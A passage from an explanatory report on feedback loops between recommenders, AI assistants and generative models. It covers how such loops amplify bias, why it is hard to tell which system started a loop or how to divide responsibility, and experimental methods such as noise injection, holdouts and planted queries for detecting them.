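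Connecting the units made the network more stable because each row of W sums to 1. A unit that learns more from its neighbours therefore learns correspondingly less from itself, and the sensitive unit benefits from its less sensitive neighbours. This seems to contradict the two-system model, but in that model the assistant's push is added to the recommender's. Whether a second system adds to the first one's influence or replaces part of it may therefore matter more than the number of systems. For example, another developer's text replaces something else in a training set of fixed size, but an assistant's suggestion does not obviously replace anything in the viewer's feed.

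The remaining tests used actual generative models. In one, four small models learned to reproduce points scattered around eight centres on a circle. More synthetic data generally moved their output further from the real points. One model was less stable than the others, and when it belonged to the strongest cycles, all four got worse. When it had a smaller role in a similar network, the damage was smaller.

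In the other test, four pretrained image models learned from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. In each round, every model generated 10,000 images and then trained on 10,000 examples, some real and some synthetic. In every network, the generated images resembled the real ones less as the synthetic share rose. Short cycles reduced the damage in this test but could speed it up in the test with points on a circle, so cycle length alone is a poor predictor. The models in these experiments did train on each other's output, but the experiments only simulate the feedback loops in this report, because the researchers fixed the network in advance and no person chose, edited or reacted to anything.

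### Differences fade while shared leanings survive

A stable network can still make its models more alike. Wei and colleagues also study models that start with different real data, and prove a limit on how much of the diversity between them remains. If the network has symmetrical links, equal shares of synthetic data and models that can reproduce their training mixtures perfectly, at most 1/(1 + λμ)² of the original diversity remains. Here λ is the ratio of synthetic to real data, and μ measures how well connected the network is. If the models draw equally on everyone's output, including their own, μ is 1. With equal amounts of real and synthetic data, λ is also 1, so at most a quarter of the diversity remains.

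When the researchers gave the CIFAR-10 models different classes of photograph, the models became more alike as the share of synthetic data rose, and did so faster in more densely connected networks, much as the OPT models did when they exchanged text. Isolated models, however, drifted apart as each deteriorated in its own way.

The same equations imply that exchange between models dilutes a leaning peculiar to one model, but neither amplifies nor weakens a leaning that all the models' real data share. This result assumes an idealised case in which models reproduce their training data faithfully. Experiments with people suggest that real systems often reproduce it less faithfully.

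### Amplification measured in people

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) measured a bias over one pass from people to an AI system and then to new people. They showed 50 participants groups of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53.08% of the time, a small bias that shrank as they practised.

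The researchers trained an image classifier on these 5,000 answers. On 300 new groups of faces, again evenly balanced, it answered "more sad" 65.33% of the time. Then 50 new participants did the task, first alone and then with the classifier. On each trial with the classifier, they gave their own answer, saw the classifier's, and could change theirs. Alone, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. With the classifier, their first answers were "more sad" 56.3% of the time on average, rising from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. Participants gave these first answers before seeing the classifier's answers for the same faces, so they must have learned its bias rather than copied its answers.

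Dividing each bias by the one before it gives a rough gain for each link. The first group leaned 3.1 points towards "more sad" and the classifier leaned 15.3 points, so that link multiplied the bias by about five. The new participants shifted by 6.4 points on average, or 42% of the classifier's bias. The whole pass roughly doubled the original bias, though in the last block of trials the factor was closer to 3.7.

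A chain made only of people did not have this effect. Glickman and Sharot had a second group study the first group's answers and then judge new faces. The second group answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, which was not significantly different from the first group's rate. A third group, who saw the second group's answers, barely changed, going from 50.6% to 51.5%.

Part of the difference came from what participants believed about the source of the answers. They changed their answer 33% of the time when the classifier disagreed with them, compared with 11% when another person did. When the researchers described the classifier as a person, participants changed their answer only 17% of the time, and the bias in the final block was 55.3% instead of 61.4%. When the researchers described a person's answers as an AI system's, participants changed theirs 32% of the time. An assistant that people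 regard as more competent than themselves may therefore have a larger gain than an equally biased friend.

AI influenced people much less in another task. Participants estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right, and an algorithm overestimated it by 25 points. After 30 trials with the algorithm, their estimates had shifted by only about 2 points. In a longer version with new participants, the bias averaged 5 points and was still growing. Participants thought an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured influence was equal. The accurate algorithm did improve their estimates, so the same mechanism can also spread correct judgements.

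The study also tested Stable Diffusion, a well-known image generator, which depicted a white man in 85% of its pictures of a financial manager. After viewing such pictures for 1.5 seconds at a time, participants chose a white man as the most likely financial manager in 38.2% of trials, up from 32.4% before. The choices of a control group that saw abstract patterns did not change significantly.

These measurements of real people are the best available evidence that a trip through an AI system can have a gain above 1, but they do not establish that the gain stays above 1. Nobody completed the circle by training a second classifier on the new participants' answers, so the factor of two from the first trip may not hold on the next. The study also did not test how long the learned bias lasted. If most of it disappeared overnight, a system that retrained once a month would pick up little of it.

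### What makes a push fade

Fresh human data weakens a loop because it contains no trace of the earlier push. If half of each system's data in the two-system model showed how the viewer would behave without either system, the gain of 0.8 would fall to 0.4, and the final amplification would fall from 5 to 2.3. The pair with a gain of 1.1 would settle at 3.4 times the original level instead of growing without limit. Real data play the same role in the work of Wei and colleagues, where the networks became unstable at different amounts of synthetic data.

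However, "real" in that theory means data from a source that never changes. The viewer's watch history and essays that people write after using an assistant do not qualify, because both can reflect the earlier push.

Saturation stops growth that would otherwise continue. If the viewer has time for only 40 videos a week, a gain of 1.1 takes her to 40 in the fourth week, and she stays there. If u had been 1 video a week instead of 10, she would have reached 40 in week 17. The push has not faded in either case, but the limit on her time determines the final level, regardless of how strong her interest was to begin with. If saturation were more gradual, with her responding less and less as the topic became familiar, her viewing could settle below the limit.

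Competing influences reduce the gain even before any ceiling is reached. Cooking videos take up places in the same feed, friends suggest other things to do, and an assistant might be designed to vary its suggestions. If an assistant responded to a history full of swimming by proposing something different, its gain could be −0.2. Adding it to a recommender with a gain of 0.5 would lower the amplification from 2 to 1.43. People's own experience can also reduce the gain. In the face experiment, the bias of participants who worked alone shrank with practice, and Glickman and Sharot suggest that people, unlike the classifier, also drew on experience from outside the task.

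The way a system turns uncertain evidence into an answer matters as well. Wei and colleagues credit earlier work by Taori and Hashimoto with showing that feedback loops in model-generated data can amplify biases that a dataset already contains. Glickman and Sharot's classifier offers a concrete example of how this can happen. They retrained it on sets of labels that had the same small bias but differed in how often they were correct:

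| Training labels | Labels that were correct | Bias in the labels | Bias of the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers, with 3% switched | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random answers with a slight tilt | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

With random labels, the faces contain no information about the answer. The most accurate strategy is to answer "more sad" every time, which matches 53% of the labels, and the classifier did that. Answering "more sad" at random 53% of the time would have kept its bias at 3 points but matched only about 50% of the labels, so training for accuracy rewarded amplifying the bias.

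A system is calibrated here if its outputs keep the proportions of its data, or if it reports a 53% probability as 53%. A recommender that expects the viewer to choose swimming 53% of the time and cooking 47% could divide the top places in those proportions, or it could put swimming first every time. The second policy turns a slight preference into a nearly uniform watch history, which an assistant may then take as evidence of a strong preference. Calibration prevents this exaggeration, but it only holds that link's factor at about 1. Whether the push then fades depends on the viewer, the other system and how much of the systems' data comes from outside the loop.

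## Why is it hard to tell which system started it?

Someone who asks which system is behind the viewer's new interest in swimming may want to know which system, person or event first prompted it, or how much each system contributed to it. The system that started the interest may not be the one that contributed most. If an assistant mentions a lake once and a recommender then turns a few curious views into a habit, the assistant started the interest, but the recommender accounts for most of the viewing.

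Which system started the loop is a historical fact, but the loop can erase the evidence of it from all the later data. Responsibility is a separate problem, because people could disagree about how to divide it even if they had complete data.

### How a loop erases its origin

In the two-system model, suppose the gain is 0.5 through the recommender and 0.3 through the assistant. One system pushes the viewer once, causing her to watch one extra swimming video in the first week. Both systems then learn from what she watched, and each replaces its earlier push with a new one.

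| Week | Prompted by the recommender | Prompted by the assistant | Extra videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, if the recommender started it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, if the assistant started it | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, in both cases | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 3, in both cases | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| 4, in both cases | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.51 |

The histories merge in the second week because only the number of videos she watched carries over from the first, and that number is the same in both. It would also be the same if a friend had talked her into watching the extra video and neither system had started anything. Even someone with perfect records from the second week onwards would need a log of what each system did in the first week to tell the three histories apart.

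More data from the second week onward would not show which system started the loop. In the coupled dynamical systems that Dean and colleagues describe, the past affects the future only through each system's current state. By the second week, the recommender is in the same state in all three histories, and so is the assistant, so both behave the same way from then on in every history.

The later weeks can also mislead an analyst. From the second week on, the recommender prompts five of every eight extra videos, whichever system started the loop, so an analyst who blamed the system with the larger current effect would always blame the recommender.

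The evidence of which system started the loop is completely erased only because both systems use the same number and neither retains any of its earlier influence. If the assistant also learned from its own chats, someone with both the chat and viewing records could tell which came first. If the assistant started the loop by suggesting the lake, the suggestion and her questions about it would appear in the chats before her viewing rose. If the recommender started it, her viewing would rise first.

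The origin can also be identifiable when the two systems update at different speeds. Suppose the assistant keeps half of its previous push each week and updates the other half from her viewing, while the recommender still replaces all of its own. A push from the recommender now produces 1, 0.65 and 0.50 extra videos in the first three weeks, while a push from the assistant produces 1, 1.15 and 1.07 because part of it persists. An analyst who knew how each system updates could then tell from the viewing record alone which one started the loop.

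It would still not rule out the friend as the cause. If her encouragement added one video in the first week and its effect then halved every week, the figures would also be 1, 1.15 and 1.07. These figures come from a model without noise, whereas a real viewer's habits vary from week to week by far more than a fraction of a video.

### How much is each system responsible for?

If the friend gives a steady push of one video a week and the gains stay the same, viewing settles at 5 videos a week when both systems learn, 2 when only the recommender learns, 1.43 when only the assistant learns, and 1 when neither learns.

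Stopping the recommender's learning therefore cuts the viewing from 5 videos to 1.43, or by 71%. Stopping the assistant's learning cuts it from 5 to 2, or by 60%. These percentages can't be shares of responsibility, because they add up to 131%. If we instead start with neither system learning, letting only the recommender learn adds 1 video and letting only the assistant learn adds 0.43, which leaves 2.57 of the 4 extra videos unassigned.

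The 71% and the 60% are both correct, but each describes what would happen if one system stopped learning and the other carried on, so they aren't shares of a single total. A door with two locks stays shut if either key is missing. By the same method, each key would get 100% of the credit for opening the door, and the two figures would add up to 200%.

The Shapley value is a rule that makes the portions add up. According to *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008), Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953, and it has become a central idea in cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can achieve together. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes it as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. To calculate it, one lists every order in which the players could join, notes how much each player adds on joining, and averages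 each player's amounts across all the orders.

Two systems can join in only two orders. If the recommender joins first, it adds 1 by raising viewing from 1 to 2, and the assistant then adds 3 by raising it from 2 to 5. If the assistant joins first, it adds 0.43 and the recommender adds 3.57. Averaged over both orders, the recommender adds 2.29 and the assistant adds 1.71, which sum to the total increase of 4.

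The Shapley value is the only way of dividing the whole total that satisfies three conditions, set out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020). Two players who add the same amount to every group receive equal shares, a player who never adds anything receives nothing, and a player's share in two games combined is the sum of the shares in each.

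These are reasonable requirements for a fair division, but they do not describe how the loop works. Both systems learn every week, and neither actually joins first or second. The averaging is a decision about fairness, and other decisions give different shares of the same 4 videos:

| Way of dividing the extra videos | Recommender | Assistant | Viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value for the two systems | 2.29 | 1.71 | Not counted |
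| Only the order with the recommender first | 1 | 3 | Not counted |
| Only the order with the assistant first | 3.57 | 0.43 | Not counted |
| Both systems strengthened together | 2.5 | 1.5 | Not counted |
| Shapley value with homepage and sidebar as separate players | 2.56 | 1.44 | Not counted |
| Shapley value with the viewer as a player | 1.36 | 1.07 | 1.57 |

The single-order rows follow the idea in *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), which uses knowledge about causes to exclude some of the orders. If the viewer had watched YouTube for years before she installed the assistant, someone might count only the order that puts the recommender first. That would assign three-quarters of the responsibility to the assistant.

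The division of 2.5 and 1.5 comes from Integrated Gradients, a method that *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) compares with the Shapley value. Here, it increases both gains from zero to full strength in tiny steps and credits each system with its part of every step. The resulting shares are proportional to the gains of 0.5 and 0.3.

The last two rows change who counts as a player. Kumar and colleagues describe a dataset in which one feature perfectly matches a sensitive feature. Two fairness audits of the same model could reach different figures because one counted the pair as a single feature and the other as two. In the loop, splitting the recommender into a homepage and a sidebar with gains of 0.25 each lowers the assistant's share from 1.71 to 1.44, although the viewing is the same. Counting the viewer as a player gives her the largest share,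 because neither system has any effect unless she responds.

Even "without the recommender" needs a definition. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that the result can vary greatly depending on what replaces an absent player. If YouTube replaced its personalised ranking with a list of popular videos, that list might still respond a little to what she watched. Suppose its gain were 0.2. The personalised ranking would then add 0.3 to the loop gain, as much as the assistant, and the Shapley value would divide the extra viewing equally between them.

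Two companies that had to share the cost of a remedy could still agree in advance to split it by Shapley value, much as game theorists use the value to divide the cost of a shared service. But they would be agreeing on a rule, and no further measurement of the loop could prove that the recommender's "real" share was 2.29.

### Why more data may not separate the causes

The calculations above assume that the gains are known. Estimating them from behaviour is hard because of what the economist Charles Manski called the reflection problem. People in the same group often behave alike, perhaps because they influence each other or because they have similar characteristics and circumstances. Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, compares this to watching a person and a mirror image move almost simultaneously. An observer who knew nothing about optics or human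 behaviour could not tell from the movements alone whether the person moved the image, the image moved the person, or something else moved both.

His earlier *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1991) gives the mathematics. In the simplest version, each person's behaviour is a personal part, w, plus c times the group's average behaviour. If everyone in the group has the same w, the average settles at w/(1 − c), the same form as u/(1 − g) in the two-system model. An average of 50 videos a week could mean that people would watch 10 on their own and c is 0.8, or that they would watch 50 on their own and c is zero. Any values in between also fit, as long as w = 50(1 − c).

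Manski distinguishes this from ordinary statistical uncertainty, which shrinks as a sample grows. Here, even unlimited data of the same kind would fit every combination equally well. A platform could record millions of viewers who had settled at 50 videos a week without learning how many of those videos the loop had caused.

An analyst can learn more from a change in viewing than from a settled pattern. If the friend loses interest and the viewing then falls by a fifth each week, the analyst can infer a loop gain of 0.8, provided nothing else changed. But two systems with gains of 0.5 and 0.3 would produce the same decline as two with gains of 0.1 and 0.7, so the analyst can't tell from the viewing how much of the gain comes from each system.

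Timing offers another clue. Manski finds that if people respond to what the group did earlier, the sequence can help before behaviour has settled, but only if the researcher has assumed the right delay. He observes that researchers usually give no evidence for the delay they assume. An AI assistant may update its memory within minutes, so if the available logs give only daily totals, the push and the response to it can fall on the same day.

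Manski also proves that a researcher who doesn't know which groups people respond to cannot discover this from their behaviour. An auditor who doesn't know which systems read which traces is in the equivalent position. Knowing more about the connections can make the problem solvable. Cohen-Cole (2004) argues that the reflection problem disappears in a more general model where people respond to several groups, which resembles systems reading different traces. These results concern people in groups, so applying them to AI systems is an analogy, although the algebra of the simplest case is the same.

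Similarity can also be mistaken for influence. In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) imagine that Joey jumps off a bridge and his friend Ian follows. Joey may have inspired Ian, or they may have become friends because both enjoy thrills. If a hidden trait affects both who becomes friends and how they later behave, observation alone cannot separate influence from similarity.

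Some researchers had hoped to use one-sided friendships to test for influence. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey does not name Ian, influence should make Joey's behaviour a better predictor of Ian's than the reverse. Shalizi and Thomas simulated 400 people whose behaviour depended on a hidden trait and never on one another. The named friend's behaviour was still the better predictor in about 77% of 5,000 runs, when a sound test would have given roughly half.

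A recommender is designed to rely on similarity, so it may show the viewer swimming videos because people with similar histories watched them. If she then starts to behave like those people, the videos may have changed her, or she may already have shared something with them that nobody recorded, such as a recent move to the coast. An assistant that also brings up swimming may have learned the topic from her watch history or inferred the same interest from her questions. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes a shared environment as another nearly universal source of confusion. During a heatwave, for example, the friend, the recommender and the assistant might all suggest swimming independently.

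Influence can even make a person's own traits look like the source of their choices. In another simulation by Shalizi and Thomas, people first chose at random and then copied their acquaintances, who tended to share a certain trait with them. The choice became associated with the trait although the trait had no effect on it, and the association later reversed within the same run. Similarly, an analyst might conclude that swimming videos appeal to people of the viewer's age when a recommender had only spread the videos among people it grouped together.

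Shalizi and Thomas note that the causes can be told apart if the recorded variables capture everything about the hidden trait that affects either people's behaviour or the ties between them. A video platform could perhaps come close to this for its own recommendations, because it can log every input its ranking system used, but nobody outside the company would have that log.

### Who has the missing record?

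Each company may see only part of the loop. Hopkins and colleagues represent AI supply chains as networks of models and datasets, and note that a developer usually knows its direct suppliers but not everything further up the chain. A developer who can see only a certain number of steps back will miss any loop longer than that.

Suppose the loop through YouTube, Gemini and a memory import into Claude began when Claude suggested the lake. Anthropic could see that the imported summary came from another assistant, but not that Claude's suggestion had led to the videos that produced its line about swimming, so the import would look like independent confirmation.

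The assistants may not have kept the missing information either, since a memory entry or an imported summary may not include the evidence it was based on. Even if YouTube and Google kept complete logs, someone would have to match them to the same person and find the first relevant event, which might have happened months earlier.

Engineers face a version of this problem within a single company. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, observe that when many classifiers feed into each other, nobody can list in advance all the ways feedback might occur. They define feedback as the difference between a model's next prediction and the one it would have made if it had never published any predictions. Logs contain only the prediction the model actually made. A strong correlation between successive predictions doesn't establish feedback, because such correlations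 are almost always present. For example, a keen swimmer would receive high scores for swimming every week whether or not the scores affected her.

In the article case, the evidence ends up in model B's weights. Hopkins and colleagues liken what goes into a trained model to the ingredients of a blended soup, because different combinations of upstream models and datasets could produce the same final behaviour. If model B began to write in a more confident tone, its developer could not tell from the weights whether the tone came from model A, several other assistants or human writers.

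The companies could try to explain their own parts of the chain to each other. Hopkins and colleagues studied chains in which each developer estimates how a small change in its model's input would alter the output, then combines that estimate with those from its suppliers. They proved that the errors can grow exponentially with the length of the chain. In experiments with small neural networks and artificial data, the combined estimates were further from those made with full access when the chains were longer or each model had more suppliers. The experiments did not include loops, but they suggest that even cooperative companies could lose track of an influence over several steps.

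Manski says that people's own accounts, like controlled experiments, can help where records of behaviour fail. For this kind of influence, however, those accounts are unreliable. Some people who used Jakesch and colleagues' slanted writing assistant, for example, did not notice the slant. The viewer might truthfully remember that she looked up the swimming club herself, but not why the idea had appealed to her. The next section covers methods that do not depend on her memory.

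### Does the origin matter if someone can cut the loop?

One could argue that people should look for the best place to cut the loop instead of trying to work out which system started it. The two-system model strongly supports this argument. From the second week on, a push from the recommender has the same effects as a push from the assistant, so any intervention works equally well against both. Choosing where to cut also doesn't require a Shapley value, only the effect of each possible cut.

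The reply works best for a one-time push that has already happened. If the recommender introduces swimming to the viewer again every month, cutting the loop keeps each push from growing, but each still has its first effect. Stopping the pushes requires knowing where they come from.

Choosing a cut also requires some of the knowledge needed to find the origin. If the viewer would watch 50 swimming videos a week without either system, there is no amplification to remove, and an intervention might only make her feed worse. Shalizi and Thomas make the same point about the bridge, where restraining Joey would help keep Ian from jumping only if Joey influences him. Viewing data alone can't identify the better cut either, because it doesn't show how a gain of 0.8 divides between the two systems. Choosing a cut is still easier than finding the origin, because engineers can study how the systems respond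 today without a record of the first week.

Which system started the loop still matters for assigning blame. A regulator deciding whether a company misled its users would need to know what that company's system did, which may have happened in the loop's first week. The most effective place to break the loop could be in the product of a company that didn't start it, and that company could reasonably object to paying for the whole remedy.

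## How can the system that started it be found?

Investigators often cannot tell from existing data which system started a loop. They can instead make a deliberate change to one system, record it and look for its effects in the other. Noise injection, holdout groups, planted search queries and watermarks all work this way. These methods show which systems influence each other today, so they can only narrow the possible origins of an interest that began last winter. For instance, if the recommender turned out to have no effect on the assistant's memory, it probably did not put the swimming entry there. Determining what happened in one person's case also requires a record of what each system did at the time.

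### Adding noise to a system's output

Wager and colleagues propose adding a small random number to each of a system's predictions and checking whether its later predictions are related to those numbers. Because a computer draws the numbers independently of the user, the season and the news, any such relationship must mean that the system's own output has fed back into its input.

For the video recommender, the test would have four steps:

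1. The recommender calculates a swimming score for each viewer and draws a random number, ν, from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ.
2. It ranks videos using the score plus ν, and logs ν.
3. After learning from the resulting views, it calculates a new score for each viewer.
4. An analyst fits a straight line that predicts the new scores from the old values of ν.

The slope of the line measures the feedback:

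estimated slope = Cov(new score, ν) / Var(ν)

A slope of 0.5 means that half of any push returns in the next score. In the two-system model, this is the gain through the recommender, pα. The precision of the estimate depends on how much the scores vary for other reasons:

standard error = (standard deviation of the new scores) / (σ√n)

Here n is the number of viewers. If there are 100,000 viewers and the standard deviation is 1 for the new scores and 0.1 for the noise, the standard error is about 0.03. A slope of 0.06 would then be barely significant at the usual 5% level, and a study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a slope of 0.09. The test would easily detect gains of 0.5 and 0.3 but would probably miss a gain of 0.05. Halving the standard error requires four times as many viewers or twice as much noise, and more noise makes the feed worse.

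Wager and colleagues show that analysts can also gain precision, without adding noise, by subtracting the part of a viewer's next score that her current score predicts. The current score is usually a fairly good predictor. If it explained three-quarters of the variance in the next score, the standard error would fall by half, to about 0.016. A more general version of the method fits a curve instead of a line, which matters if, for example, feedback appears only once a score is high enough to put a topic at the top of the feed.

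Their pilot study tested the method on simulated feedback, not on feedback in a running product. They took about 100,000 records from a search engine's logs, used half to fit a classifier and simulated feedback on the other half. About half a dozen rules created the feedback. A rule raised a certain feature by a random amount in the next period if that feature was high and the classifier's prediction was positive. They ran five simulated periods with noise of 0.1, and the estimated curve had roughly the right shape. This is encouraging because the rules broke the method's assumption that feedback simply adds to a prediction. In further simulations, including one with no feedback, the estimates were accurate.

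The engineers wanted the test because they were about to connect the classifier more closely to other predictive systems and feared that this would create loops. The method suits that purpose because nobody has to guess a loop's route in advance. However, it compares slightly higher predictions with slightly lower ones, so it cannot detect an effect that raises them all equally. If the presence of a recommender led everyone to watch more swimming, whatever their scores, the test would miss it.

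*Actions Have Consequences*, a 2026 paper, tests for outcome performativity, where a prediction alters the outcome it predicts, by randomly changing predictions. Comparing ordinary predictions with outcomes is not enough, because the person's characteristics affect both. The paper takes first steps towards calculating how many people such a test needs, but assumes the effect is the same for everyone. In the swimming case, someone with no firm tastes might respond much more than someone who already knows what she wants to watch.

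### Looking for the noise in a second system

The method extends naturally to two systems, although Wager and colleagues did not test this. The recommender would add noise to its swimming scores, and an analyst would look for it in the assistant's memory or suggestions. The slope would then measure how much of a push from the recommender reaches the assistant. Adding separate noise to the assistant's suggestions would measure the opposite direction. In the two-system model, the four slopes are:

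| Noise added to | Slope in the recommender's next push | Slope in the assistant's next push |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender | pα | pβ |
| Assistant | qα | qβ |

The loop gain is pα + qβ, so the experiment would show how much of it comes from each system, which can't be determined from viewing data alone. The four slopes can also be used to test the model, which implies that pα × qβ equals pβ × qα. If the two products clearly differed, the systems might be influencing each other by some route other than her viewing, such as Meta's direct use of chats in ranking.

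With an outcome spread of 1, noise of 0.1 and 100,000 people who use both products, the standard error is again about 0.03. But a push may be much weaker after passing through a person's behaviour and a second company's software. Detecting a slope of 0.03 with the same four-in-five chance would take about 870,000 people.

A memory entry is either present or absent, so if one user in ten has a swimming entry, the outcome has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the standard error is just under 0.01. The test would reliably detect a push of one full unit, ten times the typical size of the noise, only if the push raised the share of users with the entry from 10% to at least about 12.7%.

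Google or Meta could run such a test alone, because each has both a recommender and an assistant. Two separate companies would have to match their records for the same people and share the log of random numbers. The random numbers contain no information about anyone's interests, but matching the records is sensitive.

Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026), in *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction*, derive confidence intervals for several learners that retrain on data they have all influenced. The learners must pass the same kind of test as in the work of Narang and colleagues, and the uncertainty at each round depends on the errors from all earlier rounds. An auditor could use these results to judge how precisely the point where the learners settle can be estimated from the data. But that point is the same whichever learner moved first, so it can't show which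 one started the loop.

### Holdout groups and switching a system off

A company can also use a holdout group, leaving a system or a data connection off for a random set of users and comparing them with everyone else. This creates a larger contrast than adding a little noise, so the company may need fewer people. Wager and colleagues say they would ideally have turned their predictor off from time to time. They chose noise because engineers often build predictors deep into other software, and it may be unclear what that software should do without one.

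Another difficulty with switching off one system in a loop is that the other system still has traces of its influence. For example, the viewer whose friend adds a steady push of one video a week watches five a week when the gains are 0.5 and 0.3. The table shows her weekly viewing after the recommender's push stops, depending on how the assistant's memory works.

| Time since the switch-off | Memory updates fully each week | Memory keeps half its old push each week | Memory never updates |
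|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Week 2 | 1.75 | 2.13 | 2.50 |
| Week 4 | 1.46 | 1.72 | 2.50 |
| Eventually | 1.43 | 1.43 | 2.50 |

A one-week test would suggest that the recommender accounts for 2.5 of her videos, but removing it would eventually cut her viewing by 3.57. If the assistant never revised its memory, even a test of several years would give the lower figure. This problem also arose in the experiment on X, where people kept following the accounts they had found through the algorithm after the researchers switched it off.

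The best time to start a holdout is therefore before the systems are connected. A company that planned to let an assistant read watch histories could delay the feature for a random tenth of its users, so that there would be no data from those histories to remove from their assistants. To see how the two systems' effects combine, it could compare four groups: one with both systems, two with only one system each, and one with neither.

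Outside researchers could run a smaller version where users control the connection. They could recruit volunteers who had never linked YouTube to Gemini and toss a coin to decide whether each one should link it. Volunteers who had already linked it would be less useful, because disconnecting YouTube doesn't erase everything Gemini learned from it.

Holdouts work poorly for anything that has entered a model's weights, because a person in the holdout group still uses a model trained on everyone else's behaviour. In the article case, a developer would have to train model B twice, once with the suspect texts and once without, and this is rarely affordable for a large model.

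### Planting a marker in another company's data

Google ran a test of this kind on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in December 2010. Search Engine Land's *Google: Bing Is Cheating, Copying Our Search Results* describes what made Google suspicious. Someone who typed "torsoraphy" into Google got results for the correct spelling, "tarsorrhaphy", a type of eyelid surgery. Bing did not correct the spelling but listed the same Wikipedia page first. In October, Google also noticed that the two engines' top ten results had begun to overlap much more.

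Overlap alone proved little, because two good search engines should often agree. Google therefore created about 100 nonsense queries, such as "hiybbprqag", that returned nothing or a few poor matches on either engine. For each query, it then forced an unrelated page to the top of its own results. According to CBS News' *"Hiybbprqag?" How Google Tripped Up Microsoft*, the page did not contain the query and no links connected the two, so there was no reason for any search engine to pair them. Google compared the planted results to marked banknotes.

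About 20 engineers took laptops home, searched Google for the queries and clicked the planted results. They used Microsoft's Internet Explorer with the Bing toolbar and the Suggested Sites feature turned on. They started on 17 December, and by 31 December some of the planted pages had appeared on Bing for the same queries. Bing showed the planted result for between seven and nine of the roughly 100 queries, depending on when Google checked.

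Microsoft did not deny using such data. A director of Bing told Search Engine Land that Bing used click records from people who opted in to the toolbar as one of many ranking signals. Chapman (2011) reports in *Microsoft riled by charge Bing is a copy cat* that another executive accused Google of rigging the test to manipulate Bing's results. His complaint bears on the fairness of the test more than on its result, because the planted pages could hardly have reached Bing any other way.

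The test is direct evidence of the middle of a cross-system loop, in which Google's ranking changed what people clicked and Bing learned from the clicks. However, it shows only that one system could influence the other this way. Bing had no other evidence for the nonsense queries, but it had far more evidence of other kinds for popular searches. Google could not explain why more than 90 of the queries failed. The engineers were also following instructions, so the test did not measure how readily ordinary people follow a ranking.

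An investigator could test a recommender and an assistant in much the same way. They would set up accounts that watch videos about an obscure hobby only when the feed offers them, connect the accounts to an assistant, and ask it for weekend ideas. Since the investigator controls everything the accounts do, they would know where any mention of the hobby came from. Hosseinmardi and colleagues showed with bots that researchers can run logged-in accounts this way. But a bot has no tastes to change and does not decide whether to visit a lake, so testing the later links in the loop requires real people.

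### Experiments in people's own browsers

Browser extensions allow outsiders to experiment on real users without the platform's help. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, used one to measure a search engine's performative power, meaning how far it could change people's behaviour by changing its algorithm. For a platform whose current design is a₀, it is:

performative power = the maximum over a of the average of |z(a₀) − z(a)|

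z(a) is the outcome for a person or a search under an alternative design a, such as whether someone clicks a particular result. The formula takes the alternative that would change outcomes most. Researchers can't try every alternative, but the effect of any one they do try gives a lower bound.

The extension ran in Chrome on the computers of 85 people from September 2023 to January 2024. Each time someone searched on Google, it chose at random between the normal page and six altered ones, which swapped results or hid adverts and shopping boxes. It did this in about 40 milliseconds, before the page became visible. On Bing it tested only one swap. It recorded the position of each click but not the queries or the sites people visited. The researchers collected 56,971 clicks and kept 45,625. They dropped the clicks from each person's first four days because awareness of the study might have affected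 behaviour then.

| Change on Google | Effect on clicks |
|---|---|
| First result moves down one place | Falls from 43% to 24% of searches |
| First result moves down two places | Falls by 27 percentage points, or 63% |
| Second result moves down one place | Falls by 6 points, or 39% |
| First result moves down one place and adverts and shopping boxes appear | Falls by 66%, in searches that normally show a shopping box |

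On Bing, moving the first result down one place cut its clicks by 53%, but only 1.1% of the clicks came from Bing, so the 53% figure is uncertain. The researchers had approached the participants personally, so the sample was not representative. However, in its Google Shopping antitrust decision, the European Commission had reported a similar effect in the UK market for a two-place drop.

Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average. A search engine that learned only from clicks would therefore get data that supported almost any of these rankings. The same problem arises when an assistant reads a watch history, and in that case the researchers measured how large the problem was in ordinary use.

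Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also show how to use such a measurement to estimate effects in a second market. They imagine a shopping site that gets 80% of its referrals from Google, 70% of them while it is among the top two results. Allowing for a somewhat smaller effect in second place, they estimate that changing the arrangement would cut those clicks by about 53%. Multiplying the three figures shows that Google could redirect roughly 30% of the site's referrals. An auditor could do the same calculation for a recommender and an assistant. If a change in ranking altered a quarter of what someone viewed, and viewing made up 40% of the assistant's evidence, then a tenth of that evidence would have changed. The assistant's answers might change by much more than a tenth, though, if it builds an entire itinerary around one interest.

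The design cannot find loops without changes. It assigns each search to a group separately, so one person sees both normal and altered pages, and the analysis assumes that an altered page does not affect that person's later searches, but a loop consists of those later effects. An extension built to find loops would have to give each person the same treatment for weeks and record what a second system did during that time. Yu and colleagues' extension, which added news videos to some people's histories and not others', already assigned treatment by person.

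### Reconstructing the order of events

The viewer's own records might reveal what happened to her last winter, which experiments cannot do. In a data donation study, people download their records from each service and give copies to researchers. Comparing her dated chats with her watch history would show whether the assistant suggested the lake before or after she began watching swimming videos. Each company sees only part of the loop, but she can obtain the records from both. The next section covers her legal rights to the data.

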